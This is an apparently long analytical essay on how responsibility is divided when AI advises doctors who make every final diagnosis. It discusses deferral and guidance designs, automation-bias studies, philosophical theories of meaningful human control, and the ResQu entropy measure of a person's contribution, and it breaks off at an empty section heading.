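# Who is responsible when AI advises and a human makes every final decision

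## The claim that responsibility stays with the person who decides

Decision-support AI gives a person information, arguments or a proposed answer, and nothing takes effect until that person decides. Developers build such systems for medicine, criminal justice and policy making, where full automation carries safety risks and the law sometimes forbids it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes leaving the final decision to a person as the intuitive remedy for risky AI in general, from weapons to software engineering. This remedy assumes that whoever makes the final decision is also responsible for what follows. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that developers offer human oversight as a comfort without adequately examining what it means.

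A patient has a cough and a fever, and a chest X-ray shows a faint shadow low in the right lung that could be pneumonia or could be nothing. A hospital can use AI to read this scan in three ways.

In a recommendation-based design, the program proposes a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, and the doctor accepts or replaces it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, call this the standard model in healthcare. They expect it to become the norm in the United Kingdom because guidance from the National Health Service in England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision.

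In learning to defer, engineers train a model to decide some scans itself and pass the rest to a doctor. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed the method. The model can answer "PASS" instead of giving a diagnosis, and its training takes into account the person who decides the passed cases, including that person's biases. In common versions, which *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model scores its confidence in each case and passes on those that score below a threshold. The hospital sets the threshold by choosing the coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides alone. At 90 per cent coverage, about one scan in ten reaches the doctor, so whether a doctor judges a scan with a faint shadow depends on the model's confidence score.

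In a guidance-based design, the program describes what is visible on a scan, such as an increased opacity in the lower right lung, without proposing a diagnosis. The doctor looks at the scan, reads the text and decides. Learning to guide (LtG) means training or prompting a model to produce such text for a person who decides every case.

Let *x* be the scan, *f(x)* the machine's diagnosis, *g* the descriptive text, *h* the doctor's judgment and *y* the diagnosis that takes effect. In the recommendation-based design, *y = h(x, f(x))*, and in the guidance-based design, *y = h(x, g)*. Under deferral, *y = f(x)* for the scans the machine handles and *y = h(x)* for those it refers to the doctor. Only deferral lets a diagnosis take effect without the doctor's judgment.

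### What "by construction" establishes

*Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) argues that "responsibilities cannot be shifted" in its guidance-based design because, "by construction", the human in the loop makes all the decisions, with assistance.

This is correct as a description of the software, since *h* precedes every diagnosis. But the same is true of the recommendation-based design. If making the final call were enough to keep responsibility with the doctor, one who accepts or rejects a ready-made "pneumonia" would be just as responsible as one who reads a description, and responsibility would give no reason to withhold the recommendation. The advantage of guidance has to come from *g*, because a text without a verdict is supposed to leave the reader's judgment freer than a verdict does. That is an empirical claim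 about readers that the architecture cannot establish.

The claim can also be read more modestly, with "responsibility" meaning only the job of deciding. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini's workshop version of the paper describes deferral as a "separation of responsibilities", in which each case goes to exactly one agent, human or machine, who is then responsible for coming up with a decision. A program that is never given that job cannot take it over, so on this reading the claim is true but nearly trivial. However, the same version leaves out the sentence about shifting responsibilities and instead says the design is "preventing automation bias", which is a claim about how doctors behave. It is also more cautious elsewhere, describing the design as aimed at mitigating the problems of deferral, while the other version describes it as avoiding them entirely.

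The group has kept to the stronger language since. In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) again write of preventing automation bias and describe the decision maker as always in the loop and responsible for the final decision. Yet the way they train their program makes guidance harder to distinguish from recommendation. Radiology reports have a "findings" section, which describes the scan, and an "impression" section, which gives the radiologist's opinion of what is wrong. The program writes only findings, but the researchers tune it so that a reader of those findings will arrive at the diagnosis in the expert's impression. Text designed to lead its reader to a particular diagnosis has something in common with a recommendation, even if it never names the disease. In their ethical statement, the researchers acknowledge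 part of this problem, writing that someone could misuse the method to drive people towards decisions that serve an undisclosed third party. They rely on the explainability of the guidance and the reader's expertise to protect against such misuse.

### Deciding and supervising

Banerjee and his co-authors prefer guidance to deferral for two reasons. They expect deferral to make doctors over-trust the machine's decisions through anchoring, the habit of holding on to a first impression. Deferral also gives doctors no help with the scans the machine passes on, which are typically the hardest.

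It is hard to make both complaints against the same system. In *MedGellan* (2025), Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues write that under deferral the human remains "totally unaware" of the system when the machine takes the decision. A doctor who never sees the machine's diagnosis cannot anchor on it. The complaint about anchoring applies only where the doctor sees the machine's answer, either because the doctor may overturn it or because the system displays its tentative prediction while deferring. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and others in which displaying the prediction while deferring did anchor people.

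The complaint about unaided hard cases is better supported, though the evidence is mixed. Hemmer and others found that people felt more capable and more satisfied working on deferred cases than on randomly drawn ones. Pesenti and colleagues found a further difficulty, which is that deferral can give the doctor a skewed sample. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.21 per cent of the training images, three standard deferral methods passed on about a tenth of all scans but between 38 and 48 per cent of those in the rarer class. To test whether skew matters, the researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred galaxy images each into smooth and non-smooth. Those who received a heavily lopsided set were less accurate on the class that dominated it, apparently because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement. The participants were not radiologists, and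 that explanation is exploratory. If the result carries over, a machine can affect a person's final decision merely by choosing which cases to pass on.

Part of the trouble is that deferral gives the doctor two jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The doctor decides on the scans the machine defers and supervises its diagnoses of the scans it keeps. No diagnosis goes out on a deferred scan until the doctor acts, but the machine's diagnosis of a scan it keeps stands unless the doctor intervenes. Supervisors sometimes fail to intervene. The Straits Times column cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car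 drive straight into an object.

A guidance-based design removes the supervisor's job by construction, but this gain is easily lost in implementation. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes learning to guide (LtG) as a framework in which the human is "always responsible for the final decision". The paper's program first screens each X-ray for 14 labels, then writes arguments for and against each one it has flagged. In the paper's tests, the decision maker cannot review anything the screen has marked absent. If the screen drops pneumonia, the patient's result is "no pneumonia" without anyone having decided it. On average, the screen missed about 43 per cent of the findings present in the test scans.

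### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against better evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, reproduces the classic definition by Mosier and others, which treats the bias as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, as when a doctor sees a clear lung but signs "pneumonia" because the program proposed it, and omission errors, as when a doctor overlooks a shadow because the program did not flag it.

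Commission errors can be very common among people who make every final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The suggestions were staged, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital, but they show that making the final decision does not prevent automation bias.

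Withholding the recommendation prevents the simplest commission errors, because a guidance-based design gives the person no proposed answer to follow. But omission errors can still occur when the system fails to flag a problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns prescribers of mistakes. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, but when the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people working without any software. A description that leaves out a faint shadow could mislead a doctor in the same way, and nothing in LtG's design rules this out.

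To count such errors fairly, researchers have to separate people who erred because of the machine's output from people who would have been wrong anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a method from a review by Goddard and others. Researchers record each participant's first judgment, show the machine's output, and count the correct first judgments that participants abandon after seeing wrong output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

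### The senses of responsibility

Now suppose the guidance program leaves the faint shadow out of its description. The doctor, who is forty scans behind, reads the text, glances at the image and signs "no pneumonia". The patient goes home and dies. The doctor made the final decision, but he contributed little to it, since he would have signed whatever the text pointed to. He feels little responsibility because he sees the miss as the program's mistake. The family still blames and sues him because his is the only name on the report. When the hospital's investigators ask for an explanation, he cannot say why the program left the shadow out.

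To call this doctor "responsible" without saying in which sense is to run together at least five things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Sense | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | How much a person's own contribution shaped the outcome | Formal measures; experiments with and without the AI; override rates, the share of cases in which people depart from the machine's output |
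| Felt responsibility | How responsible the decision maker judges himself or herself to be | Decision makers' own answers in experiments and interviews |
| Blame | How responsible other people judge the decision maker to be | Observers' verdicts on described cases; public reactions to real ones |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or be punished under the law | Statutes and court judgments |
| Accountability | The duty to explain a decision to others and to bear consequences for it | Institutional rules, inquiries and case reports |

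Whether the doctor truly decided, or only signed, is a further question, and it calls for philosophical argument about what deciding requires.

The senses are connected, though more loosely than everyday speech suggests. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts a person as causally responsible if he or she was a cause of the outcome, however minor. The doctor meets that test because the diagnosis would not have taken effect without his signature. A colleague who studied the scan for ten minutes would meet it equally, which is why the table defines causal responsibility as a matter of degree. The paper treats being a cause as necessary for moral responsibility and for legal liability, but not sufficient for either. To deserve blame, a person must also have been able in practice to act otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen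 short of a duty or a standard of care. A doctor with forty scans waiting and no means of knowing what the program omits may not meet some of these conditions and still be blamed. Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone.

The person who decides may be held legally liable for reasons that have little to do with his contribution. Lawton and colleagues point out that a negligence claim against a clinician needs less evidence than a claim against a software company, in which the patient must identify and prove a defect in the product. The clinician's employer usually pays, through vicarious liability, but only if the clinician is found at fault, and *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that the lawsuit harms the clinician professionally and personally whoever pays. Doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial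 Intelligence*, an interview study in psychiatry, disagreed about who would be liable. One expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

Lawton and colleagues favour designs that show information or predicted outcomes instead of a recommendation. They think clinicians would accept liability more readily for a decision in which they have "genuine understanding and agency", but they grant that such designs may not remove that liability. The claim that "responsibilities cannot be shifted" may therefore be roughly accurate in the legal sense, and the doctor's grievance is that he cannot pass on even the share that belongs to the developer.

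The doctor in the example feels too little responsibility, but people can also feel too much. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in errors often feel responsible even when the organisation around them is at fault, and some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. In the laboratory, felt responsibility follows contribution more closely. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared a theoretical value for a person's responsibility with a value measured from behaviour and with the person's own assessment. The theoretical value predicted the self-assessment, with about half of the effect direct and half through what people had done.

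The tests that Banerjee and his co-authors have published for their guidance systems since 2024 use models to simulate doctors. These tests can show whether a text leads its reader to the correct diagnosis, but not how responsible a doctor would feel after signing or whom a bereaved family would blame.

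## Philosophical arguments about what makes someone the decision maker

Written out as an argument, the claim that responsibility stays with the doctor runs as follows:

1. In a guidance-based design, a person issues every decision.
2. Whoever issues a decision is responsible for it.
3. Therefore, the person is responsible for every decision.

The first premise describes the software and is true as long as the program does not rule out diagnoses before the doctor sees them. The philosophical dispute is about whether issuing a decision makes someone responsible for it, in the sense of deserving blame if it is a bad one.

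Even if both premises are true, they support a weaker conclusion than the slogan that "responsibilities cannot be shifted". Two people who steal a piano together are each responsible for the theft, and neither one's guilt reduces the other's. Similarly, a doctor and the developer of the program can both be responsible for a missed pneumonia. To show that the doctor alone is responsible, the designers would need to add that whoever issues a decision relieves everyone else who shaped it of responsibility, which is much harder to believe.

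### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he controlled it (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what he was doing and what might come of it (the knowledge condition). A man who signs a contract while someone else forces his hand across the page lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the vial lacks knowledge. Issuing a decision is therefore not always enough to make someone responsible, and the question is whether a doctor who acts on an AI's advice resembles either of them.

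*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out Fischer and Ravizza's influential account of "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the process behind the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own. A process responds to reasons if it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and to act on it, in a broad enough range of circumstances. The process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which includes seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those decisions. Phobias and coercive threats undermine responsiveness to reasons, while manipulation, indoctrination and strong nudging undermine ownership.

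The hurried doctor glanced at the image and signed, while a colleague studied it for ten minutes. The colleague would notice a shadow whether or not the text mentioned it. The hurried doctor would have signed "no pneumonia" even if the shadow had been somewhat larger and the text still hadn't mentioned it. Both have full authority over the diagnosis, but only the colleague's decision responds to the state of the lung.

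A defender of the design can answer with an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves use. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, a doctor who chooses to rely on a text is responsible for what follows. This is a good answer when the doctor had time to look and did not bother. But the person tossing the coin freely chose that method and knows how a coin behaves, whereas a hospital doctor usually did not choose the program and may have no figures on what it leaves out.

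The hurried doctor's ignorance excuses him only if it is not his own fault. A drunk driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash, yet we hold him responsible because he chose to drink. Philosophers call this "tracing" responsibility back to an earlier choice. In the doctor's case, responsibility traces back to whoever caused the hurry, which is the doctor if he put off his scans until the last hour of the shift, but largely the hospital if it gave him forty scans to read in an hour.

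A narrower premise still holds: whoever issues a decision is responsible for issuing it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses academic peer review to show how this differs from making the judgment. A reviewer who submits objections written by a language model, and cannot evaluate them, remains formally responsible for a judgment he did not make. Ye calls such a judgment "unowned" and proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome and respond to challenge. A reviewer who has independently assessed the model's criticism, agrees with it and can defend it has made it his own, even though he did not write it.

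Ye proposes the test in a short position paper but does not try it out there. Still, the test explains what the doctor who glanced and signed did wrong. He is to blame for signing without looking, which is a different fault from misreading a scan. That leaves open who is to blame for the missing shadow.

### Meaningful human control

In a harder case, a ward doctor at night cannot open the image and has only the program's description of it. She reads the description carefully and reasons from it correctly, but she will still send the patient home if the program left out the shadow.

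Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed their theory of meaningful human control for cases in which a person learns the facts through a machine. They started from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments had endorsed such control without a detailed account of what it meant. In their view, being in the loop is not enough. A person may be able to intervene in one part of a process but have no influence over parts that matter more morally, or may lack the information or options to use the influence she has. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

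Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. The idea comes from Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold it were it true and would not hold it were it false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It sorted its pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. For the ward doctor, tracking the lung requires two things to be true:

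- If the lung had a shadow, she would believe, on reading the text, that it had one.
- If the lung had no shadow, she would not believe, on reading the text, that it had one.

If the program tends to omit faint shadows, the first statement is false for them, however carefully she reads. The theory requires only a reasonable threshold of reliability, but someone has to decide how many missed shadows are acceptable, and the ward doctor probably did not.

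The condition also leaves open whose reasons the system must track. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't always track its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of others in the chain, such as designers or policy-makers. Suppose a hospital wants fewer false alarms and has its supplier tune the program to pass over faint marks. The program then responds to the hospital's reasons, and the doctor who signs carries out a policy on acceptable misses that she may not know exists.

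In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) describes a problem of "decision ownership", which arises when it is hard to tell whose value judgments a decision reflects. The problem is most obvious when an AI recommends an action, but Zeiser argues that it also arises when the AI supplies only descriptive information. If that is right, replacing recommendations with descriptive guidance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

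Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, describes a program that helps a civil servant decide how often to send the rubbish truck through a neighbourhood. It offers three options, each with an argument: keep to twice a week, because that is the default; go up to three times, because the neighbourhood produces more rubbish than most; or cut back to once, because residents have not paid their collection fees. The program favours none of them, and Michael says that the civil servant is responsible for deciding. Yet he denies that the human is fully back in control, because the civil servant might never have considered cutting the service if the program had left out that option or given a weaker argument for it.

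*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that a system influences a decision before anyone sees a list of options, when it turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. Ji also criticizes debates about oversight for concentrating on the professional and neglecting the person the decision affects. A patient who wants to question a diagnosis would have to question the description it is based on. The doctor is unlikely to have checked that description, and the patient is even less likely to have seen it.

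The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects it may have, and the second is that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for those effects. The ward doctor knows that a family would blame her, but she does not know what the program omits. The developers may know, but they have told everyone, including themselves, that the doctor is always responsible.

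Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in the military. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. Commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. Assuring people that responsibility stays with the doctor can therefore contribute to a failure of responsibility, because it can lead those who best understand the program to think that someone else must answer for it.

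As a remedy, the theory gives operators a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult. To make the check, the ward doctor might need access to the image and a plain statement of how often the program misses each kind of finding. If she had both and ignored them, she would be responsible for the missed shadow.

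### The responsibility gap and its critics

In 2004 Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for harm by a learning machine for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* identifies two assumptions behind the idea: that some AI systems are so autonomous that neither their designers nor their users have the control or knowledge that responsibility requires, and that the systems cannot be responsible themselves. If both are true, a machine could cause severe and unjustified harm for which nobody is responsible.

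Requiring a human to make the final call guarantees that someone can be named as the decision maker, but if that person lacked control or knowledge, the responsibility gap remains. *The Decision No One Authored*, an essay on a personal website, similarly argues that meaningful human control can ensure that an outcome traces back to a person and still leave an "answerability gap", because that person never exercised judgment over how the decision was framed.

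Several philosophers reject the responsibility gap or play it down. Tigard argues that no such gap exists, because our ways of holding people responsible are varied and flexible enough to deal with harm by machines. Even where nobody deserves punishment, someone may owe the victim an explanation or redress. Königs questions whether any gap would be as troubling as the debate assumes. Kiener asks whether people can close the gap at will by taking responsibility for what a machine has done. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that AI systems can themselves deserve blame.

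Part of this disagreement is about words. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that some writers ask whether an AI system can deserve punishment, while Kiener is concerned with answerability, the obligation to explain and justify conduct.

Kiener's idea offers perhaps the best reading of the claim that responsibility stays with the doctor. The doctor's signature would work like a promise to answer for the diagnosis, whatever her share in producing it. But a promise that an employer demands as a condition of the job is hardly voluntary. The doctor also cannot explain why the program left out the shadow, so she would be promising something she cannot do. The argument that machines can be blameworthy helps the designers less, because if a program can deserve blame, some of the responsibility may belong to it, and the claim that responsibility cannot shift is false.

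Formal work on voting suggests why a single final decision maker is attractive. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that reach a decision by combining their members' judgments on several criteria. If such a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among the members, it must be a dictatorship, in which one agent determines the outcome. The theorem is about people voting, and applying it to a doctor and a program would need further argument. But it suggests that clear, undivided responsibility requires one person to actually determine the decision. A doctor who signs whatever the program's text points to has the formal power to do this but determines little.

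*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) finds a related trade-off by sorting systems by the person's role. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process continue or stop it, like a driver who can only accept or reject a single proposed route. In "endpoint action", the machine does its work, then the person answers one real question, and that answer becomes the output. A question is real if different answers can lead to different results. In "involved interaction", the machine and the person pass the work back and forth, and the person answers more than one real question.

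A guidance-based design like the one in the pneumonia example is an endpoint action, because the program writes its text and the doctor's diagnosis is the result. Chiodo and colleagues argue that responsibility is relatively easy to assign in such a system, but that the person cannot see most of the machine's work. More exchanges between the person and the machine would reveal more of that work but make it harder to tell whose contribution led to an error. They call this trade-off unavoidable. However, an endpoint action makes it easy to establish only who acted last, and they themselves warn against making that person bear the whole liability.

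### The moral crumple zone and Green's critique

The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody will take the blame for a failure, whereas the moral crumple zone, which Elish described in 2019, is the worry that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Yeung, in a report for the Council of Europe, described people in this position as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

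The two worries are compatible, because a doctor may be blamed for a missed shadow even if nobody deserves the blame. The danger of undeserved blame is greatest when a system leaves the person little room to act. *Don't blame me* (2026), which uses people overseeing drones to test the problem, notes that restricting an overseer's options weakens her responsibility and can in extreme cases make her a scapegoat.

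Many governments let public bodies use algorithms on condition that a human oversees them. Green (2022) argues that people are mostly unable to do what these rules expect, such as spotting and correcting the algorithm's errors. The requirement nevertheless makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool then causes harm, the agency that bought it and the company that built it can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

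Chiodo and colleagues warn of the same danger from the engineer's side. In what they call a "two-way deferral of responsibility", the people using a system rely too much on the machine, while its designers rely on those people for safety. The claim that responsibility cannot shift encourages designers to do this. If the doctor is always responsible, a developer has less reason to find out how often the text omits a shadow.

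This does not mean that hospitals should remove the doctor. A flawed program is still flawed without one, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that even a person who can only stop a machine may have a crucial safety role. Green's argument is also about rules that have people correct an algorithm's output, whereas a guidance-based design gives them no verdict to correct. His argument applies to guidance only if people overlook what is missing from it much as they overlook errors in an algorithm's output. If they do, calling them the decision makers would make the system seem safer than it is.

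### The dignity argument

So far, the reasons for having a human make the final decision have been that it improves decisions or provides someone to blame. Susienka (2026) gives a different reason in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that in some cases a machine's decision would be an injustice even if human experts agreed that it was correct. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who have duties to the particular people before them.

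Susienka's argument rests on what Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. A person facing life in prison, or the refusal of a treatment that could save her, is entitled to a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for her life. The decision maker must "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgment for this individual and facing its consequences. Susienka argues that a machine cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Its conclusions also rest on statistics about similar people, whereas the person is owed a judgment about her own case.

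She also worries about the effect on people who hand over their decisions. Judges who regularly apply a sentencing law to real defendants have repeated occasions to ask whether the law is just. If they leave that task to a machine, they may lose the habit of asking and the sense that the answer is up to them.

This is a serious reason to want a human to make the final decision, and it would remain one even if machines became more accurate. But it requires more of that person than a signature. Susienka holds that someone who merely reports a machine's output, rather than endorsing a judgment, has not acted as a moral agent at all. She is sceptical of the compromise in which people may override a machine, since psychological and institutional pressure will make them reluctant to do so. Guidance does better on this point because the doctor has to form her own diagnosis, though the doctor with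 forty scans who signs whatever the text implies gains nothing from it.

Susienka isolates the moral loss by supposing that the machine and the experts agree, so her argument is weaker on how to weigh dignity against accuracy. It leaves open how many additional missed pneumonias a hospital should accept to avoid that loss. She concedes that a machine's decision may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer one. She would leave the boundaries to public deliberation. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to specialisms such as radiology, where the doctor who reads the scan may never meet the patient. The physician who explains the diagnosis at the bedside seems better placed to give recognition respect, whether a person or a machine read the image.

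### The comparison with human advisers

Defenders of guidance can point out that nobody gathers all the evidence for their decisions alone. A judge hears the evidence that lawyers chose to present. A physician relies on a radiologist's report without checking the scan, and on a medical history that a junior colleague condensed from a long conversation. We still say that the judge and the physician decided. If relying on evidence that others selected removed responsibility, few people in courts or hospitals would be responsible for their decisions.

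A doctor can be responsible for a decision based on evidence someone else selected when there are good grounds to trust the selection. This defeats the simplest objection to guidance, that such reliance rules out responsibility. In one respect, a program can offer better grounds for trust than a colleague. A hospital can run it on a thousand scans with known diagnoses and count what it leaves out, which would be difficult to arrange for every radiologist on the staff.

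However, the comparison does not show that the person who decides bears all the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who has a duty to check his aircraft but must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of the checking. If an accident is not his fault, they may be responsible. The pilot's responsibility is limited to his own part because other people are responsible for the rest. Replacing a human adviser with a program changes this arrangement in at least three ways.

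One difference between a judge and a doctor advised by AI is that opposing sides challenge the evidence the judge receives. In an adversarial trial, each side selects evidence in its own interest, but the other side can cross-examine the witnesses and present what was left out. This is partly why the judge can rely on selected evidence. Some guidance programs imitate this process by writing arguments for and against a diagnosis. But a single program writes both sides, and it writes no argument for a diagnosis that its initial screen has dropped.

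Outside court, a physician can call the radiologist to ask whether she looked at the bottom of the right lung. The radiologist can look again and say what she saw the first time. A language model can also answer follow-up questions, but it may not accurately explain why it omitted the shadow. Michael makes this point about a common technique in which engineers train a second, simpler model to explain the first. The second model's explanations describe conditions that happen to hold in the data, not how the first model made its prediction. There is similar reason to doubt a model's explanation of its own omission.

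Accountability also changes. A radiologist who signs a report may face a complaint or a lawsuit if she misses a shadow, which gives her a reason to be careful. The doctor can say he relied on her report, and most people would accept that as at least a partial defence. When a program writes the report, nobody is accountable in the way she was. Her share of the responsibility should pass to the supplier or to the hospital that bought the program, but a patient will find it easier to pursue the doctor, as Lawton and colleagues observed of negligence claims. The doctor may end up answering for work that two people used to answer for. A hospital could prevent this by naming someone to answer for the quality of the program's guidance, as a radiologist answers for a report.

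Finally, a program's blind spot affects patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist's affects only the patients whose scans she reads. Colleagues who work with her for years may learn to allow for her blind spot, but an update from the supplier can replace the program's overnight with a different one. A second opinion also offers less protection, since another doctor who reads the same program's description will miss the same shadow. An error that recurs across thousands of scans is easier to detect and to correct everywhere at once, but detecting it takes records from many patients, which the supplier and the hospital can collect and a doctor reading one description cannot. The supplier and the hospital must therefore be responsible for finding such errors, even though they never sign a diagnosis.

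## Measuring how much of a decision is the human's

The hurried doctor and the careful colleague both sign every diagnosis, so their signatures cannot show how much each contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a number that might show this. It is based on the idea that a person adds nothing to the machine's output if every decision they make could be predicted from it. The number measures only causal responsibility. Whether someone with a low score deserves blame also depends on control and knowledge.

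### Entropy and the ResQu score

ResQu uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Imagine guessing a doctor's next diagnosis without seeing the scan. If the doctor finds pneumonia in half of all scans, the guess is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the doctor finds it in a tenth of them, "no pneumonia" is usually a safe guess, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the doctor never finds it, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. With *X* for the doctor's diagnosis and *p(x)* for the share of scans that receive diagnosis *x*, the formula is:

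*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*

Now suppose the guesser can see the program's diagnosis, *Y*. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over the program's possible outputs, is the conditional entropy *H(X|Y)*. In its general form, ResQu takes account of everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended. Where the machine passes on only a classification and the person has the last word, it reduces to the share of the original uncertainty that is left:

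*Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)*

Suppose the program and the doctor each diagnose pneumonia in half of many scans, and they agree on 80 per cent of them. Whatever the program's diagnosis, the doctor gives the same one with a probability of 0.8. The remaining uncertainty is therefore −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. Since *H(X)* is 1 bit, the score is also 0.72. The score is 0 at 100 per cent agreement, 0.29 at 95 per cent, and 1 at 50 per cent, which is how often two unrelated coin tosses would agree.

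A doctor who departs from the program in a fifth of cases thus scores 0.72, not 0.2. The score also depends on how common each diagnosis is, so the override rate alone is a poor guide to how much people contribute. Suppose the doctor and the program each find pneumonia in 5 per cent of scans and their diagnoses are unrelated. They will still agree about 90 per cent of the time, because both usually find no pneumonia, but the doctor scores 1. If the two diagnoses were equally common, the same rate of agreement would give a score of about 0.45.

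The score's formula is misprinted in Equation 1 of *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, the 2019 paper in which Douer and Meyer tested the model. The equation expands the numerator as *H(X,Y) − H(X)*, where *H(X,Y)* is the entropy of the two diagnoses taken together. The correct expansion is *H(X,Y) − H(Y)*, as in the 2018 paper. Both versions give the same score when both outputs split evenly, because *H(X)* and *H(Y)* are then equal. But if the program flags half the scans and the doctor confirms half of those and flags none of the rest, the correct formula gives 0.62 and the misprinted one 0.85.

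### Predictions for an ideal user

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves a human operator to decide whether to fire. They assumed an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and gives its output exactly the weight it deserves. They described the abilities of the operator and the machine by their sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a detector distinguishes targets from non-targets.

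The operator's score falls as the machine improves and rises as the operator improves. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, the score is below 0.2, even though the operator can overrule the machine every time. When the two are equally sensitive, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6 if both are good and between 0.6 and 0.8 if both are poor, because a poor machine's advice adds little to the operator's own judgment, even when that judgment is also poor.

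An operator can contribute more to the decision when their priorities differ from the designers'. If the designers have set the machine to put avoiding misses above almost everything else, an operator who cares more about false alarms should discount its warnings, however sensitive it is. In one calculation, an operator with a third of the machine's sensitivity scored below 0.1 when the two had similar thresholds for firing, and 0.4 to 0.5 when the thresholds differed more than tenfold.

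The model also gives the same score to a human in the loop, who must approve each shot, and a human on the loop, who can only stop it. This is because both receive the same information, and the model ignores time and assumes that people act whenever they judge that they should. It therefore misses cases like the Volvo experiment, where the drivers did not intervene before the collision.

### The two laboratory experiments

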